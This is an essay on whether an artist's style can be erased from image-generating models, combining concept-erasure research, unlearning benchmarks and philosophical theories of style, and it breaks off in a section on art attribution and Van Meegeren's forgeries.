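# Can an artistic style be removed from a generative model?

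## What would it mean to remove a style from a model?

Text-to-image generators make pictures from written prompts, and many can imitate an artist named in the prompt. Since about 2023, researchers have been trying to remove particular imitations from finished models. They call this concept erasure, and the "concept" may be a style, a celebrity's face, a cartoon character or nudity. What a developer should remove, and how to tell whether it is gone, are less clear for a style than for a face.

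Requests to remove a style from a model usually start with an artist's name. Kelly McKernan, a painter in Tennessee, paints nymphlike women in acid colours, in a style that RealClearBooks' *Is A.I. Art Stealing from Artists?* (2023) describes as a blend of Art Nouveau and science fiction. In 2022 McKernan found their name in more than 12,000 public prompts on the chat server of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The pictures looked to McKernan like "unfinished sketches in my head", according to TIME's *Kelly McKernan*. Commissions for book covers and album art were becoming scarce at the same time, and McKernan blamed clients who could now type the name and get something close enough for much less money. In January 2023 McKernan and two other artists sued Midjourney and two other companies (a later section covers the law). People have kept using artists' names in prompts since then.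 My Modern Met's *These Artists, Architects, and Directors Are the Most-Used Prompts for Generative AI* reports that the company Kapwing found the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha's name in 230,794 Midjourney prompts, and PetaPixel's *The Most Prompted Photographers on AI Image Generator Midjourney Revealed* (2025) gives a count of 46,791 for the photographer Annie Leibovitz.

McKernan is also a standard test case in erasure research, usually alongside Vincent van Gogh. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) used both. *TRCE* (2025) uses Van Gogh for its "famous artists" test and McKernan for its "modern artists" test, with 20 prompts for each. *TEA* (2026) tests the same pair on an old and a newer version of Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights anyone can download. Van Gogh is a convenient test case because most people recognise his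 style, but he is among the most reproduced painters in the world, so a result about him may not carry over to an illustrator with a few hundred pictures online.

### How a generator gets from a name to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers need a very large set of pictures with captions. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, ran their experiments on 168 million public images, each with a long caption that another model had written. At each training step the software takes a picture, mixes random noise into it, and has a neural network predict the noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. Training then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error:

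$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \tau(c)) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$, and $\tau(c)$ is the caption in numerical form. (Many systems first compress the picture and do all this on the compressed version.)

The network can learn a style through this procedure even though no step deals with style specifically. When the noise is heavy, the caption is the best clue to the original image. If captions containing "Van Gogh" tend to accompany thick strokes and strong yellows, the network makes smaller errors by predicting them whenever the name appears. It learns this association the same way it learns to associate "dog" with four legs, and in the same weights.

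The numerical form $\tau(c)$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that a text encoder computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A name therefore corresponds to something more like a neighbourhood of embeddings than a single point. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, added random noise to a prompt's embedding and found that the model still produced the named thing with high probability. They also point out that neighbourhoods overlap, and that those of "man" and "woman" share so much that suppressing one damages the other.

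To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. It predicts the noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps until a picture is left. At each step it usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)]$$

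The number $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and Zeng and colleagues set it to 12 in their baseline. Engineers call this guidance. For a prompt such as "a subway platform in the style of Van Gogh", the bracket combines the pull towards subway platforms with the pull towards Van Gogh, and the formula has no separate term for the style. Zeng and colleagues note that most leading systems now train with a newer method, flow matching. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) puts it in the same family as diffusion because both learn a route from noise to picture, though flow matching learns a straighter one.

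A language model writes a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), rather than by removing noise as a diffusion model does. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the earlier ones, and the probability of the whole text is the product $\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. The prompt is the beginning of the sequence, so asking for a page in the style of a named novelist changes the probabilities of many small word choices. Some image generators also produce a picture piece by piece in this way, as Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models*. *Obliviate* (2026) reports erasing Van Gogh's style from several of them, so the problem is not limited to diffusion models.

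### Adding a style and taking one away

Adding a style to a finished model is easy. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of examples, such as a few dozen pictures by one artist. Another is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The most common kind is called LoRA. Detaching the adapter removes the style and restores the old model exactly. A style learned in the original training has no such detachable part. The weights might still keep it separate enough from everything else to be removed, but only experiments can show whether they do.

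Machine unlearning, the field that tries to make a trained model lose something, grew out of European data-protection law, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. Researchers wanted to know whether a model could lose the influence of one person's records without being completely retrained. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call that goal removal and distinguish it from suppressing unwanted outputs. They argue that most of what is called unlearning for generative models is suppression, which makes some outputs less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model can never produce them.

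The standard for judging data removal is the retain-only model, a new model trained from scratch on all the training data except the part to be forgotten. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) count unlearning as successful if the altered model behaves like the retain-only model on every input, or $f_{\text{unlearn}}(x) \approx f_{\text{retain}}(x)$ for all $x$.

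Retraining on this scale takes a lot of computing time. Gandikota and colleagues cite 150,000 hours of processor time for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had filtered explicit images out of the training set. The filtering only partly worked. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

Removing a style also requires deciding which training images the model should forget. Van Gogh's paintings clearly belong in that set, but it is less clear whether photographs of Van Gogh mugs, students' copies, or the work of a living painter who learned from him do. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Spiderman. If a developer deletes only the copyrighted images, pictures of people in Halloween costumes remain, but deleting everything related would also remove comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue.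 They class artistic style as a "higher-order concept", something a model puts together from patterns across many examples, and say that methods for deleting data cannot target it directly. Gandikota and colleagues had earlier taken a similar view from an engineering perspective, arguing that erasing a style differs from unlearning known items because the examples behind a style are a large and unknown subset of the training data.

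The retain-only model is still useful because it gives some idea of how a model behaves when it hasn't been trained on a style. Cho and colleagues used a benchmark that shows the same objects in 50 styles, and trained models on it without Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. When prompted for Van Gogh, these models produced a wrong style with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, and the style was consistent across different random starts. Two of the erasure methods they tested instead produced pictures with hardly any style. So erasing Van Gogh from a model can give quite different results from leaving him out of its training. However, blue, wavy pictures do bear some resemblance to Van Gogh's, and Cho and colleagues built their base models by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could already imitate him. If the retain-only models also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, they already contained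 some information about his style.

### Three things "the style" could mean

One way a developer could act on McKernan's complaint is to break the link between the artist's name and the style. A filter that rejects prompts containing the name is a crude way to do this, but users who have the weights can switch it off, so researchers prefer to change the model. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers through which the prompt affects the image. Van Gogh's style then disappeared from images prompted with his name, while other artists' styles barely changed. This may be most of what McKernan wants, since McKernan's name had become a keyword, but it doesn't address users who describe the pictures without naming anyone.

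In four strong generators, Van Gogh's name calls up a stock version of a few famous paintings. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Starry Night*, gave the models 1,000 neutral prompts with his name attached and had three people check each picture for features the prompt had not requested. A swirling sky like the one in *The Starry Night* appeared in about 55% of the pictures, a saturated blue and yellow palette in about 52%, and cypresses in roughly 17%.

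Removal can also target the look itself, however a user asks for it. When Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned the layers that do not depend directly on the prompt, they removed parts of Van Gogh's look everywhere, including from other artists' styles, as one would expect if painters share features. *Obliviate* adds that a style fills the whole canvas through brushstroke, colour and texture, so an erasure method cannot be confined to one region as it might be for an object. *StyleDecoupler* (Jia, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes style as deeply entangled with what a picture shows.

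McKernan's case is arguably harder than Van Gogh's. The complaint concerns an individual style, the style of one artist. But Art Nouveau is a general style, a set of features that works by many artists can share, and Mucha has as good a claim to it as McKernan does. Removing the flowing line and the acid colour would take them away from other people too, and if the developer leaves them in, it is not obvious how much of McKernan's look has gone.

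The last candidate is the artist's way of working, meaning the choices behind the look. Xing and colleagues list period, composition, motif, palette and brushwork, and insist that these depend on context. A swirling sky suits a night scene from Van Gogh's time at Saint-Rémy but not a still life in the muted earth tones of his Paris years. Some philosophers hold that individual style consists in something like this, as the next section explains. A generator that had learned this way of working would paint a subway platform as Van Gogh might have chosen to paint one. The audit of stock features suggests that current generators mostly do not do this when given only the artist's name, so there may be little of this kind to erase. Xing and colleagues got closer to the artist, but they did so with period notes, reference works and a separate planning program, all outside the generator, and erasing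 something from its weights would leave those in place. McKernan's remark about unfinished sketches is some evidence that there is more to erase. It is one person's impression, but McKernan is the person best placed to judge, and the remark is about pictures McKernan had not yet made.

### Three tests

Whichever target a developer picks, it counts as a removable unit only if it passes three tests.

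1. A developer can change it without changing subjects or other styles.
2. Afterwards the model cannot produce it in response to any ordinary request.
3. It does not return with little effort.

These requirements are stricter than what counts as success in most of the literature. "Erasure" here means any change to a trained model that is meant to stop it from producing a style, whether or not the model still can. "Removal" is the stronger result, in which the model has lost the ability to produce the style.

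Researchers already measure much of the damage that erasing one concept does to others. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, require that close neighbours of the target survive, after finding that an existing method for erasing one breed of dog spoiled other breeds. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) checks whether a model can still draw stars after Van Gogh has been erased. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) scores erasures on the loss of the target, the survival of other styles and the survival of subjects. Its ten targets include both Impressionism and Monet, and it is hard to say what the right result would be for that pair, since it would be strange for a model to lose Impressionism but keep Monet intact.

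An ordinary request is anything a normal user might type: the name, a misspelling of it, the title of a painting, or a plain description. Shi and colleagues set a much weaker standard, requiring the target to disappear only for prompts that contain its own words. Pham and colleagues show that rephrasing a prompt can bring back concepts that a keyword-based method had supposedly erased. This result reflects a distinction that Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) draw in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* between a model that steers away from a concept and one that has lost it. Either may return a harmless picture when the prompt includes the name. Lu and colleagues also found that more thorough erasures tended to do more harm to unrelated concepts, so a method may pass one of these tests but do worse on another as a result.

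Automatic scores can mislead as well. Two of the methods in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* score 100% for removing the target style, across all ten styles. These scores were computed with CLIP, a network that gives texts and images comparable embeddings, so 100% means that CLIP no longer matched the pictures to the style's name. *EGLOCE* (2026) warns that an image's CLIP similarity to an artist's name can fall even when people see no difference.

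"Little effort" should be measured against the effort needed to teach the style to the retain-only model. Cho and colleagues cite earlier work in which erased material came back after further tuning, sometimes on unrelated data. This can suggest that erasure failed, but it would be unfair to require that an erased model be unable to relearn a style, since anyone with a folder of McKernan's paintings can train an adapter, even for a model that was never trained on them. If the erased model needs about as many pictures and as much training as the retain-only model to acquire the style, the erasure has probably left little of it behind. If it needs far less, the style was still partly there.

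## What is an artist's style?

Researchers who test an erasure usually treat style as separable from subject. For example, they ask the model for a subway platform in the style of Van Gogh and expect a successful erasure to produce the platform without the style. Long before image generators existed, philosophers were debating whether style and subject can be separated this way. They also disagree about whether a style resides in the pictures, the artist, or the people looking. This matters for removal because a developer can only remove what the model learned in training.

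### Manner and matter

On the traditional view, an artist's subject is what they say or show, and their style is how they say or show it. The philosopher Jenefer Robinson connects this view with ancient rhetoric, in which style meant diction and syntax (*Artistic style*, 1998). Many who hold this view add that style requires a choice between ways of doing the same thing. The art historian Ernst Gombrich illustrated this with an anecdote in which Winston Churchill told his barber that a man of such limited resources could not presume to have a hair style (repeated in Bradley, *Pictorial Representation and the Significance of Style*, 2015).

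In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found many faults in the definition of style as a chosen way of treating a subject. Architecture, abstract painting and most music have style but no subject. He also rejected the idea that style requires a choice among ways of saying exactly the same thing. That would require exact synonyms, and he had argued decades earlier that no two terms have exactly the same meaning. In his view, style requires only that subject and manner can vary separately, which they can, since works on many subjects may share a style.

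Goodman also argued that some differences of style are differences in what the artist says. If one historian tells the story of a period through its battles and another through its social changes, he counts this as a difference of literary style even if their prose is alike, and one just as marked as a difference in wording. He reasons that a writer's subject can be part of their style because writing about Renaissance battles is a way of writing about the Renaissance. He applies the same reasoning to Vermeer, de Heem and two other Dutch painters, whose different subjects were different ways of depicting Dutch life in the seventeenth century. Not every change of subject is a change of style, though, since the historian of battles can move on to another century and keep the same style.

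If Goodman is right, the requirement that an erasure leave subjects alone must be applied with care. For example, generators sometimes add cypresses when a prompt names Van Gogh. Adding them to a scene that doesn't call for them is plausibly part of the model's version of Van Gogh's style, so a thorough erasure should stop it, but the model should still be able to draw a cypress when a user asks for one. A method that suppresses whatever tends to appear alongside the name could easily damage that ability too.

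The literary critic A. C. Bradley raises a more radical objection. A poem's subject, such as the fall of man, is something that other poems can share. Its content is that subject as this particular poem realises it, and nobody can separate that content from the form. Bradley says the same of painting. If someone altered the visible details of a Constable, it might still depict the same landscape, but it would give a different experience and would no longer be the same painting. If he is right, nobody can remove the style from a picture and leave its content intact.

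But I don't think this argument rules out removal, because it is about appreciating a finished work. Bradley follows the philosopher Peter Lamarque, who holds that whether two works have the same content depends on the interests of the person asking. A developer's interest is fairly coarse, such as whether the picture still shows a subway platform. For that purpose, subject and style can vary separately, even if an art lover would say that a platform without the brushwork is a different picture altogether.

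### Style as a cluster of features

Goodman replaced the formula with his own definition, in which a work's style consists of the features of its symbolic functioning that are characteristic of an author, period, place or school. A characteristic feature links the work to one maker or time and not to others. It need not appear in every work, and it may be characteristic only in combination with other features.

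"Symbolic functioning" covers what a work says or depicts, what it expresses, and what it exemplifies. Exemplification is Goodman's term for what a sample does. A tailor's swatch is a sample of its colour and texture, but not of its size or shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) summarises his account as "possession plus reference". The swatch has the colour and stands for it. On this theory, a painting expresses sadness by exemplifying it metaphorically, since canvas and paint cannot literally be sad.

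Goodman uses this condition to separate style from mere identifying marks. A label, a letter from the composer, the chemistry of the pigments and the artist's signature may all help to show who made a work. None of them is something that the work says, expresses or exemplifies, so none belongs to its style. His best example is a deliberately silly statistic. Suppose that an unusually large share of the second words in a novelist's sentences begin with consonants. This might identify the author, and Goodman admits that many real features of style are also statistical, or take great pains to discover. He still excludes it, because the novels are no more a sample of that pattern than the swatch is a sample of its own size. (A later section asks how well statistics can separate an author's style from the subject.)

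Training a generator doesn't separate an artist's style from other features that identify the work. A network learning to predict pictures with "Van Gogh" in the caption can use anything that helps, including a signature in the corner. If erasure only stopped the model from producing the signature, the style would remain. Conversely, a program that recognised the artist by a pattern viewers don't notice might still recognise his work after the visible style was gone.

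On Goodman's account, a generator can produce pictures in an artist's style, such as Van Gogh's, and it might also lose the ability to do so. His definition of style does not depend on the artist's intentions, and he allows that one author's work can, by extension, be in the style of another. He even speaks of a sunrise in Mandalay style.

The model would have to lose a combination of features. Goodman thought that nobody could compile a fixed catalogue of stylistic properties, and that people normally recognise a style without being able to break it into parts. In McKernan's case, a developer could therefore leave the flowing Art Nouveau line and the acid colour in the model for everyone to use, provided that the model no longer combined them in McKernan's way. But a user could then list the features in a prompt, and if the model can follow that description, an ordinary request still brings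 the style back.

Critics of this kind of account reply that a work can have the features without having the style. Bradley discusses Robinson's example of two canvases that look exactly alike, each a red field with three thin vertical bands. One is by the abstract painter Barnett Newman. The other is Robinson's plan for a living room, and the bands mark where a screen, a sofa and shelves will go. Robinson holds that only the painting has Newman's style, because only Newman gave the bands an aesthetic purpose. Bradley concludes that a style cannot be a list of features, because then the furniture plan would have Newman's style too.

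Goodman has a better reply to this than Bradley allows. He counts towards style only what a work symbolises when it functions as a work, and in a footnote he excludes the use of a poem as a message in a military code. The bands on the plan stand for furniture, so the plan lacks Newman's style on Goodman's definition too. The drawback of this reply is that the difference between the canvases now lies in how people use them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman holds that what something exemplifies is relative to established use. But a generated picture on a book cover is used as a picture, so it could still have McKernan's style.

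Bradley also argues that the features view has the order wrong, because people need to know what style a work is in before they can tell which of its features are stylistic. Bradley draws partly on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", versions of Picasso's *Guernica* in relief. Its members would see Picasso's own canvas as a strangely flat guernica, cold and lifeless where other viewers find it violent. Bradley infers that someone could copy Picasso's surface features perfectly and still not have his individual style. The problem of order seems less serious for a generator, because captions group the works in advance. Goodman himself said that people usually discover a style by starting from works they already know to be by one artist.

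### Style in the artist

The idea that copying the features is not enough owes much to the British philosopher Richard Wollheim. Riggle (2015), in *Personal Style and Artistic Style*, explains Wollheim's distinction between general and individual style as a difference in how each relates to the features of a work. A general style, such as rococo, simply is a set of features. An individual style is something in the artist that explains why the work has the features it has. Wollheim said that individual style therefore has "psychological reality", and he described three parts of the process behind it:

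- concepts that let the artist treat things such as outlines, shading and brushstrokes as resources;
- rules for using those resources, including higher rules that coordinate the others;
- a disposition to act on the rules.

Riggle gives the example of a painter who avoids outlines, keeps the lighting even and uses only earth tones, all under a higher rule that the canvas should be simple and clean. Riggle suggests we can imagine that rules like these played a role in Giorgio Morandi's style. Robinson adds that Wollheim thought a painter's style was also partly a matter of motor habits and motor memory.

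Wollheim thought that general styles explained nothing about a painter's work, and that historians could redraw them whenever their interests changed. Bradley reports a reply by the philosopher Jason Gaiger, who argued that historians revise these categories to get them right, and that the categories help people understand the pictures. Bradley accepts this but keeps Wollheim's basic contrast between what is internal and what is external to an artist.

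Because of that contrast, erasing Impressionism from a model is different from erasing Monet's style. Impressionism is only a look, so a model can have all of it and could in principle lose all of it, although a developer would still have to decide what counts as Impressionism. Monet's style was something in Monet, so a model has at most its effects or an imitation of it.

A network might well learn a rule such as "keep to earth tones" from pictures alone, and nothing in Wollheim's description of concepts and rules obviously excludes software. It is less clear whether a network could have the disposition, and Wollheim admitted that he had little to say about that part of style. Riggle imagines an art student who has learned every available technique and can paint anything in a thousand ways. The student likes some of these ways as an observer, but none appeals to him as his own way of painting.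 He has the concepts and the rules but still no individual style. A generator that switches between artists on request seems a lot like this student.

### Personality, real and apparent

In 1985 Robinson proposed that what the student lacks is the expression of a personality. On this theory, a work is in an artist's individual style if it expresses the artist's lasting traits of mind and character, rather than passing moods. These traits shape the work and leave a trace in it. The theory explains why subject matter belongs to style when the choice of subject expresses the artist's character, and why a signature, which expresses nothing of the kind, usually does not. It also explains why a style is coherent, since the personality it expresses is coherent.

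Robinson also supplied the best-known counterexample. Tolstoy was arguably querulous and intolerant, but the personality readers find in *Anna Karenina* is understanding and compassionate. Riggle adds the case of a neurotic, half-crazed painter who sets out to make serene pictures and succeeds. Riggle also quotes Flaubert's advice to live like a bourgeois in order to be fiery and original in one's work.

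Robinson responded by replacing the artist's real personality with an implied one, the personality that seems to lie behind the work. Similarly, for Walton, a work in a flamboyant style is one that appears to have been made flamboyantly, however the artist actually worked. This accounts for Tolstoy, but Riggle objects that Robinson set out to explain style as something real in the artist's mind, and a merely apparent personality is not real in that sense.

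An implied personality is useful to someone trying to erase a style because it is visible in the output. A generated picture can seem to come from a restless or gentle person as easily as a painting can. But an implied personality is much too broad to define the target. A developer who removed everything that suggested a restless temperament would remove the styles of many painters. Walton also accepted that how a work appears to have been made depends partly on what the viewer already knows. In a test, two judges might therefore disagree about whether a model still produces McKernan's style after erasure because only one of them knows that a machine made the pictures.

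Some writers give the audience a larger role. Robinson describes the view that readers and viewers construct the "implied author" whose operations give a work its style. Robinson also describes the more extreme position of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who treated unified style as one of the principles a culture uses to assign certain works to an "author". On this view, style doesn't exist apart from that social practice. If Foucault was right, breaking the link between McKernan's name and a kind of picture would be closer to full removal than it first seems, because the name is much of what makes the pictures one person's. The removal would also be less secure, since the public could attach the name to the same pictures again.

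The extreme view does not easily explain one of Goodman's observations. He asked why a style should matter more than some quality that a patient viewer might find in a random selection of works. Part of his answer was that a viewer can test and refine a grasp of an author's style on further works by the same author, whereas a random selection offers no further cases. Listeners who know some Haydn can often recognize a piece of his that they have not heard before. Convention may explain why people care about grouping music by composer, but it doesn't explain why listeners can apply the grouping so well to new pieces.

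### Style as the expression of ideals

Riggle proposes that an artist's style expresses the artist's ideals instead of the personality. *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals* (Hopkins and Riggle, 2021) develops this proposal in detail. On this account, a work is in an artist's individual style when it expresses the ideals the artist has for that work. An ideal is a conception of artistic excellence that the artist identifies with and is guided by, such as making work that is bold, calming or clean. This avoids the Tolstoy problem, since an intolerant man can hold compassion as an ideal for his novels.

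Ideals, unlike traits, set a standard. A painter who values economy but produces a cluttered canvas has fallen short of that ideal, whereas a cheerful person who is gloomy one morning hasn't failed at anything. The painter doesn't have to work out the ideal in advance. They may start out vaguely drawn to the minimal and discover that they value economy only by accepting some changes and rejecting others.

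Hopkins and Riggle divide the question of what puts a work in an artist's style into two. The first, **Belonging**, is what it takes for a work to be in a particular individual style. The second, **Ownership**, is what makes that style this artist's. They expect the answer to Ownership to lie in history, because people usually credit a style to whoever created or developed it. Separating the questions allows for an artist with several styles, such as Picasso, and for people who work in a style they don't own, such as forgers and workshop assistants. The theory of ideals is an answer to Belonging. It also depends on history, because a work can only express ideals that helped to shape it. By contrast, any work with the right qualities is in a general style, whatever shaped it.

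Removing a style from a model concerns Belonging, specifically whether the pictures the model makes can belong to the style. No change to the model's weights affects Ownership, since McKernan's style remains McKernan's no matter how many generators imitate it.

Hopkins and Riggle's main test case is clouds. They ask the reader to imagine that Camille Corot, the French landscape painter, didn't think the way he painted clouds reflected his ideals, and could as well have made them bluer or crisper. In that case, the way he painted them is not part of his style. But the fact that he painted clouds arguably is, because he seems to have wanted to capture the quiet beauty of the everyday, and partly cloudy days suited that aim. El Greco's style includes how he painted clouds but not the fact that he painted them. He wanted exaggeration and feverish excess, which doesn't require clouds, but any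 clouds he painted had to share the energy of his elongated figures.

They then imagine a student who learned to paint clouds from El Greco and paints them that way because of his training, not because of any ideal. The student's clouds look exactly like El Greco's. On the ideals theory, they are part of El Greco's style but not the student's. On the rival theories, they are part of the student's style too. If style expresses an "artistic personality", meaning the dispositions an artist regularly shows in making art, the student's clouds are stylistic because he has a settled disposition to paint them like that. If style is an implied personality, the same turbulent clouds will normally imply the same restless person.

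Readers who don't share the intuition about the student have little reason to accept the verdict, and Hopkins and Riggle concede that some may disagree about which features count. A follower of Goodman could say that the clouds express turbulence whatever the student had in mind. The case still shows that, if the ideals theory is right, inspecting the clouds alone could not show whether they are part of the painter's style.

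The same theory treats identifying marks differently. A painter's regular brand of paint may help to show who made a picture, as a signature does, but it is not normally stylistic. It could become stylistic if the painter chose industrial decorator's paint out of disdain for the idea that art is loftier than manufacture. Flaws can also become part of a style. Julia Margaret Cameron's photographs are smudged and unfocused because she mishandled the developing process, but she seems to have accepted the results, so they count as part of her style. A flaw would not count if the artist had been unable to correct it. A developer who wanted to separate Cameron's style from her accidents would therefore need to know something about Cameron as well as her photographs.

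A generator may be in the student's position. It learned to make swirling skies from examples, and as far as anyone knows it has no ideals for its pictures. The stock skies that Xing and colleagues counted fit this comparison, since a painter guided by Van Gogh's aims would not put one over every scene. On this reading, the model has only the look of Van Gogh's style, so that is all an erasure can remove.

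Hopkins and Riggle say that the student's clouds are not in the *student's* style, but they do not discuss whether the clouds are in El Greco's. On the weakest sense of "express" that they consider, a work expresses an ideal if the ideal helped to cause the work to be as it is and someone could discover this by examining the work. Van Gogh's ideals shaped his paintings, the paintings shaped the model's weights, and the weights shape the output. If such an indirect route counts, a generated picture could express his ideals. It would not express them in the stronger senses that Hopkins and Riggle also consider, in which the artist intends to communicate the ideals or comes to understand them through the work. They treat the student as a case of mere rote learning, which suggests that they would resist the indirect route, but the weakest definition alone does not exclude it.

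A later refinement of the theory gives "the look" a more exact meaning. On this version, a work in an individual style must have a *Gestalt*, an organisation that people can experience as a whole, and the Gestalt must express the artist's ideals. Someone could grasp the Gestalt without grasping the ideals, and a good imitation offers roughly that experience.

This part of the theory helps to explain why erasing a style might be difficult. Ideals are abstract, so a painter idealises clean, sparing work rather than thin lines as such. That ideal affects the line, the palette, the composition and which parts of the subject to include, and each of these features has to serve several ideals. A style of this kind would be spread through the whole picture, as the engineering paper *Obliviate* also reports, and an erasure would have no single feature to target. Hopkins and Riggle describe this unity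 as a tendency and accept that some artists' work may lack it, so some styles may be easier to separate into features than others.

The look still matters. The clients who stopped commissioning McKernan presumably wanted a cover that looked right, and they could get one from a generator even if it captured none of McKernan's aims. Removing the look would be enough to address the complaint about lost commissions.

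### Could a computer have a style?

Hopkins and Riggle discuss this question briefly in a footnote, along with paintings by cats and elephants. They leave open whether such work can really have style. They suggest that if it can, people may find style there only because they already know it from human work. They don't think these cases refute the idea that style depends on the artist's psychology, but say the matter deserves more investigation.

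Arthur Danto, another American philosopher, thought, as Robinson explains it, that artists do not choose their styles from a range of options but can only paint in accordance with who they are. On this view, a forgery has no style, even if nobody can distinguish it from the original, because it deliberately imitates another artist's work and does not genuinely express its maker. A machine's imitation would presumably have no style either. Hopkins and Riggle, however, say that human forgers can work in someone else's style.

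Recent writing on AI art and creativity bears on whether a model could have aims of its own. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) accepts that generative systems make genuinely new things and can appear to be agents, but argues that the rules defining them only model certain functions of agency and cannot amount to agency. Matravers argues in *There's no such thing as AI art* that an AI, unlike a human artist, stakes nothing on its decisions. If either is right, a generator has no ideals to express, so on Hopkins and Riggle's theory it has no individual style.

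Helliwell (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Can AI Create with flair?* that AI can have flair. The philosopher Berys Gaut had argued that AI could not be creative because it lacked flair, which his definition of creativity requires along with value and originality. The disagreement shows that philosophers have not settled what such systems lack, but flair is not the same as style, so Helliwell's argument doesn't show that a generator could have an individual style.

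A generator's own style is separate from its ability to imitate someone else's. A model could have a recognisable style of its own without being able to imitate McKernan closely, or vice versa.

The person writing the prompt may also have ideals. *Art in the Time of AI* argues that human intention gives meaning to AI-generated revivals of past styles, and that human intervention remains indispensable. On the ideals theory, a user who rejects forty pictures and keeps the one that is spare enough might be expressing an ideal. If that user shares McKernan's ideals, some of the resemblance to McKernan's work comes from the user, and changing the model's weights will not remove it.

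## How do experts tell whose hand made a painting?

If an individual style is something in the artist, as Wollheim held, it should leave traces in that artist's work that other people's work lacks. Art historians look for such traces to decide who made an undocumented picture, a task called attribution. Those who do this mainly by eye are known as connoisseurs, and they speak of recognising an artist's "hand". A developer who wants to remove one artist's style must also identify what belongs only to that artist.

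### Documents, materials and looking

A contract, letter or early inventory may link a picture to its maker, and its provenance, the record of its later owners, may show that it is the same picture as the one in those documents. Specialists also learn who an artist's main collectors were and what their stamps looked like, according to Kallir (2026) in *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?*. Kallir, who compiled the catalogue of the Austrian artist Egon Schiele's works, warns that some of the paperwork is fake.

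Laboratory tests can date a wooden panel from its tree rings and reveal drawing under the paint with infrared light. They can also identify pigments, and one invented after the artist's death counts heavily against an attribution. *17th-century copies of a 15th-century early Netherlandish painting* (2026) combines technical and historical evidence to investigate two later copies of a panel thought to be by Petrus Christus. In Kallir's view, such tests can rule an artist out but can't establish that the artist made the work, since other people had the same materials. Rubens's workshop in Antwerp is an extreme case. The Rubens scholar Nils Büttner points out in CODART's *On AI and Connoisseurship* (2023) that Rubens and his assistants used the same ready-primed panels and the same pot of paint, so chemistry seldom shows which of them was painting.

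Specialists then have to judge from the picture. Kallir's institute receives more than 100 supposed Schieles a year. About 95% turn out to be fakes or misattributions, and its staff can dismiss most of them just by looking. These figures come from the institute itself and don't show how often it is wrong, and few outsiders are in a position to overrule it.

### Ears, hands and first impressions

In the 1870s and 1880s Giovanni Morelli, an Italian trained in medicine and anatomy, tried to turn this kind of looking into a method. He reasoned that painters concentrate on what viewers notice, such as faces, poses and colour, and that imitators copy those features. Painters do ears, fingernails and the folds of drapery largely by habit, he thought, and imitators overlook them. These forms should therefore vary little within one painter's work and a good deal between painters. Morelli published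 drawings of ears and hands from pictures he considered securely attributed, and compared doubtful pictures with the drawings.

Morelli's most famous result was attributing a sleeping Venus in Dresden to Giorgione. The museum had catalogued it as a copy by Sassoferrato of a lost Titian. A sixteenth-century note that describes a sleeping Venus by Giorgione, with parts finished by Titian, supports this attribution, and most scholars came to agree with it.

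The method can fail because a careful copyist reproduces the ears too, and an assistant may learn the master's way of painting hands. It also needs a set of securely attributed paintings, which earlier connoisseurs had assembled without the method.

Max Friedländer, a German specialist in early Netherlandish painting who later directed the Berlin picture gallery, distrusted Morelli's lists. He thought that someone who knew a painter's work well enough would recognise a new example at once from its overall impression and find reasons afterwards. He suspected that Morelli had really worked this way too. Büttner says the method behind such intuition is to compare a painting with works whose attribution is as secure as possible, and that the choice of comparisons is inevitably subjective.

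An advantage of Morelli's method is that a sceptic can check the attribution by looking at the ear. A connoisseur using Friedländer's method can consider everything at once, including how well the picture is painted, but a sceptic can test that judgement only by how often the connoisseur has been right, which is hard to measure because often nobody ever finds out who made a painting.

### The false Vermeers

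The answer did emerge in the case of Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whose own work had fallen out of favour with critics. In the 1930s he spent several years in the south of France learning to forge Vermeer. He scraped down a genuine seventeenth-century canvas and used pigments available to Vermeer. Fresh oil paint stays soft for decades and dissolves in alcohol, so he mixed his colours with a synthetic resin and baked the picture until it was hard. He then rolled the canvas to crack the paint and darkened the cracks with ink so that they seemed to be filled with old dirt.

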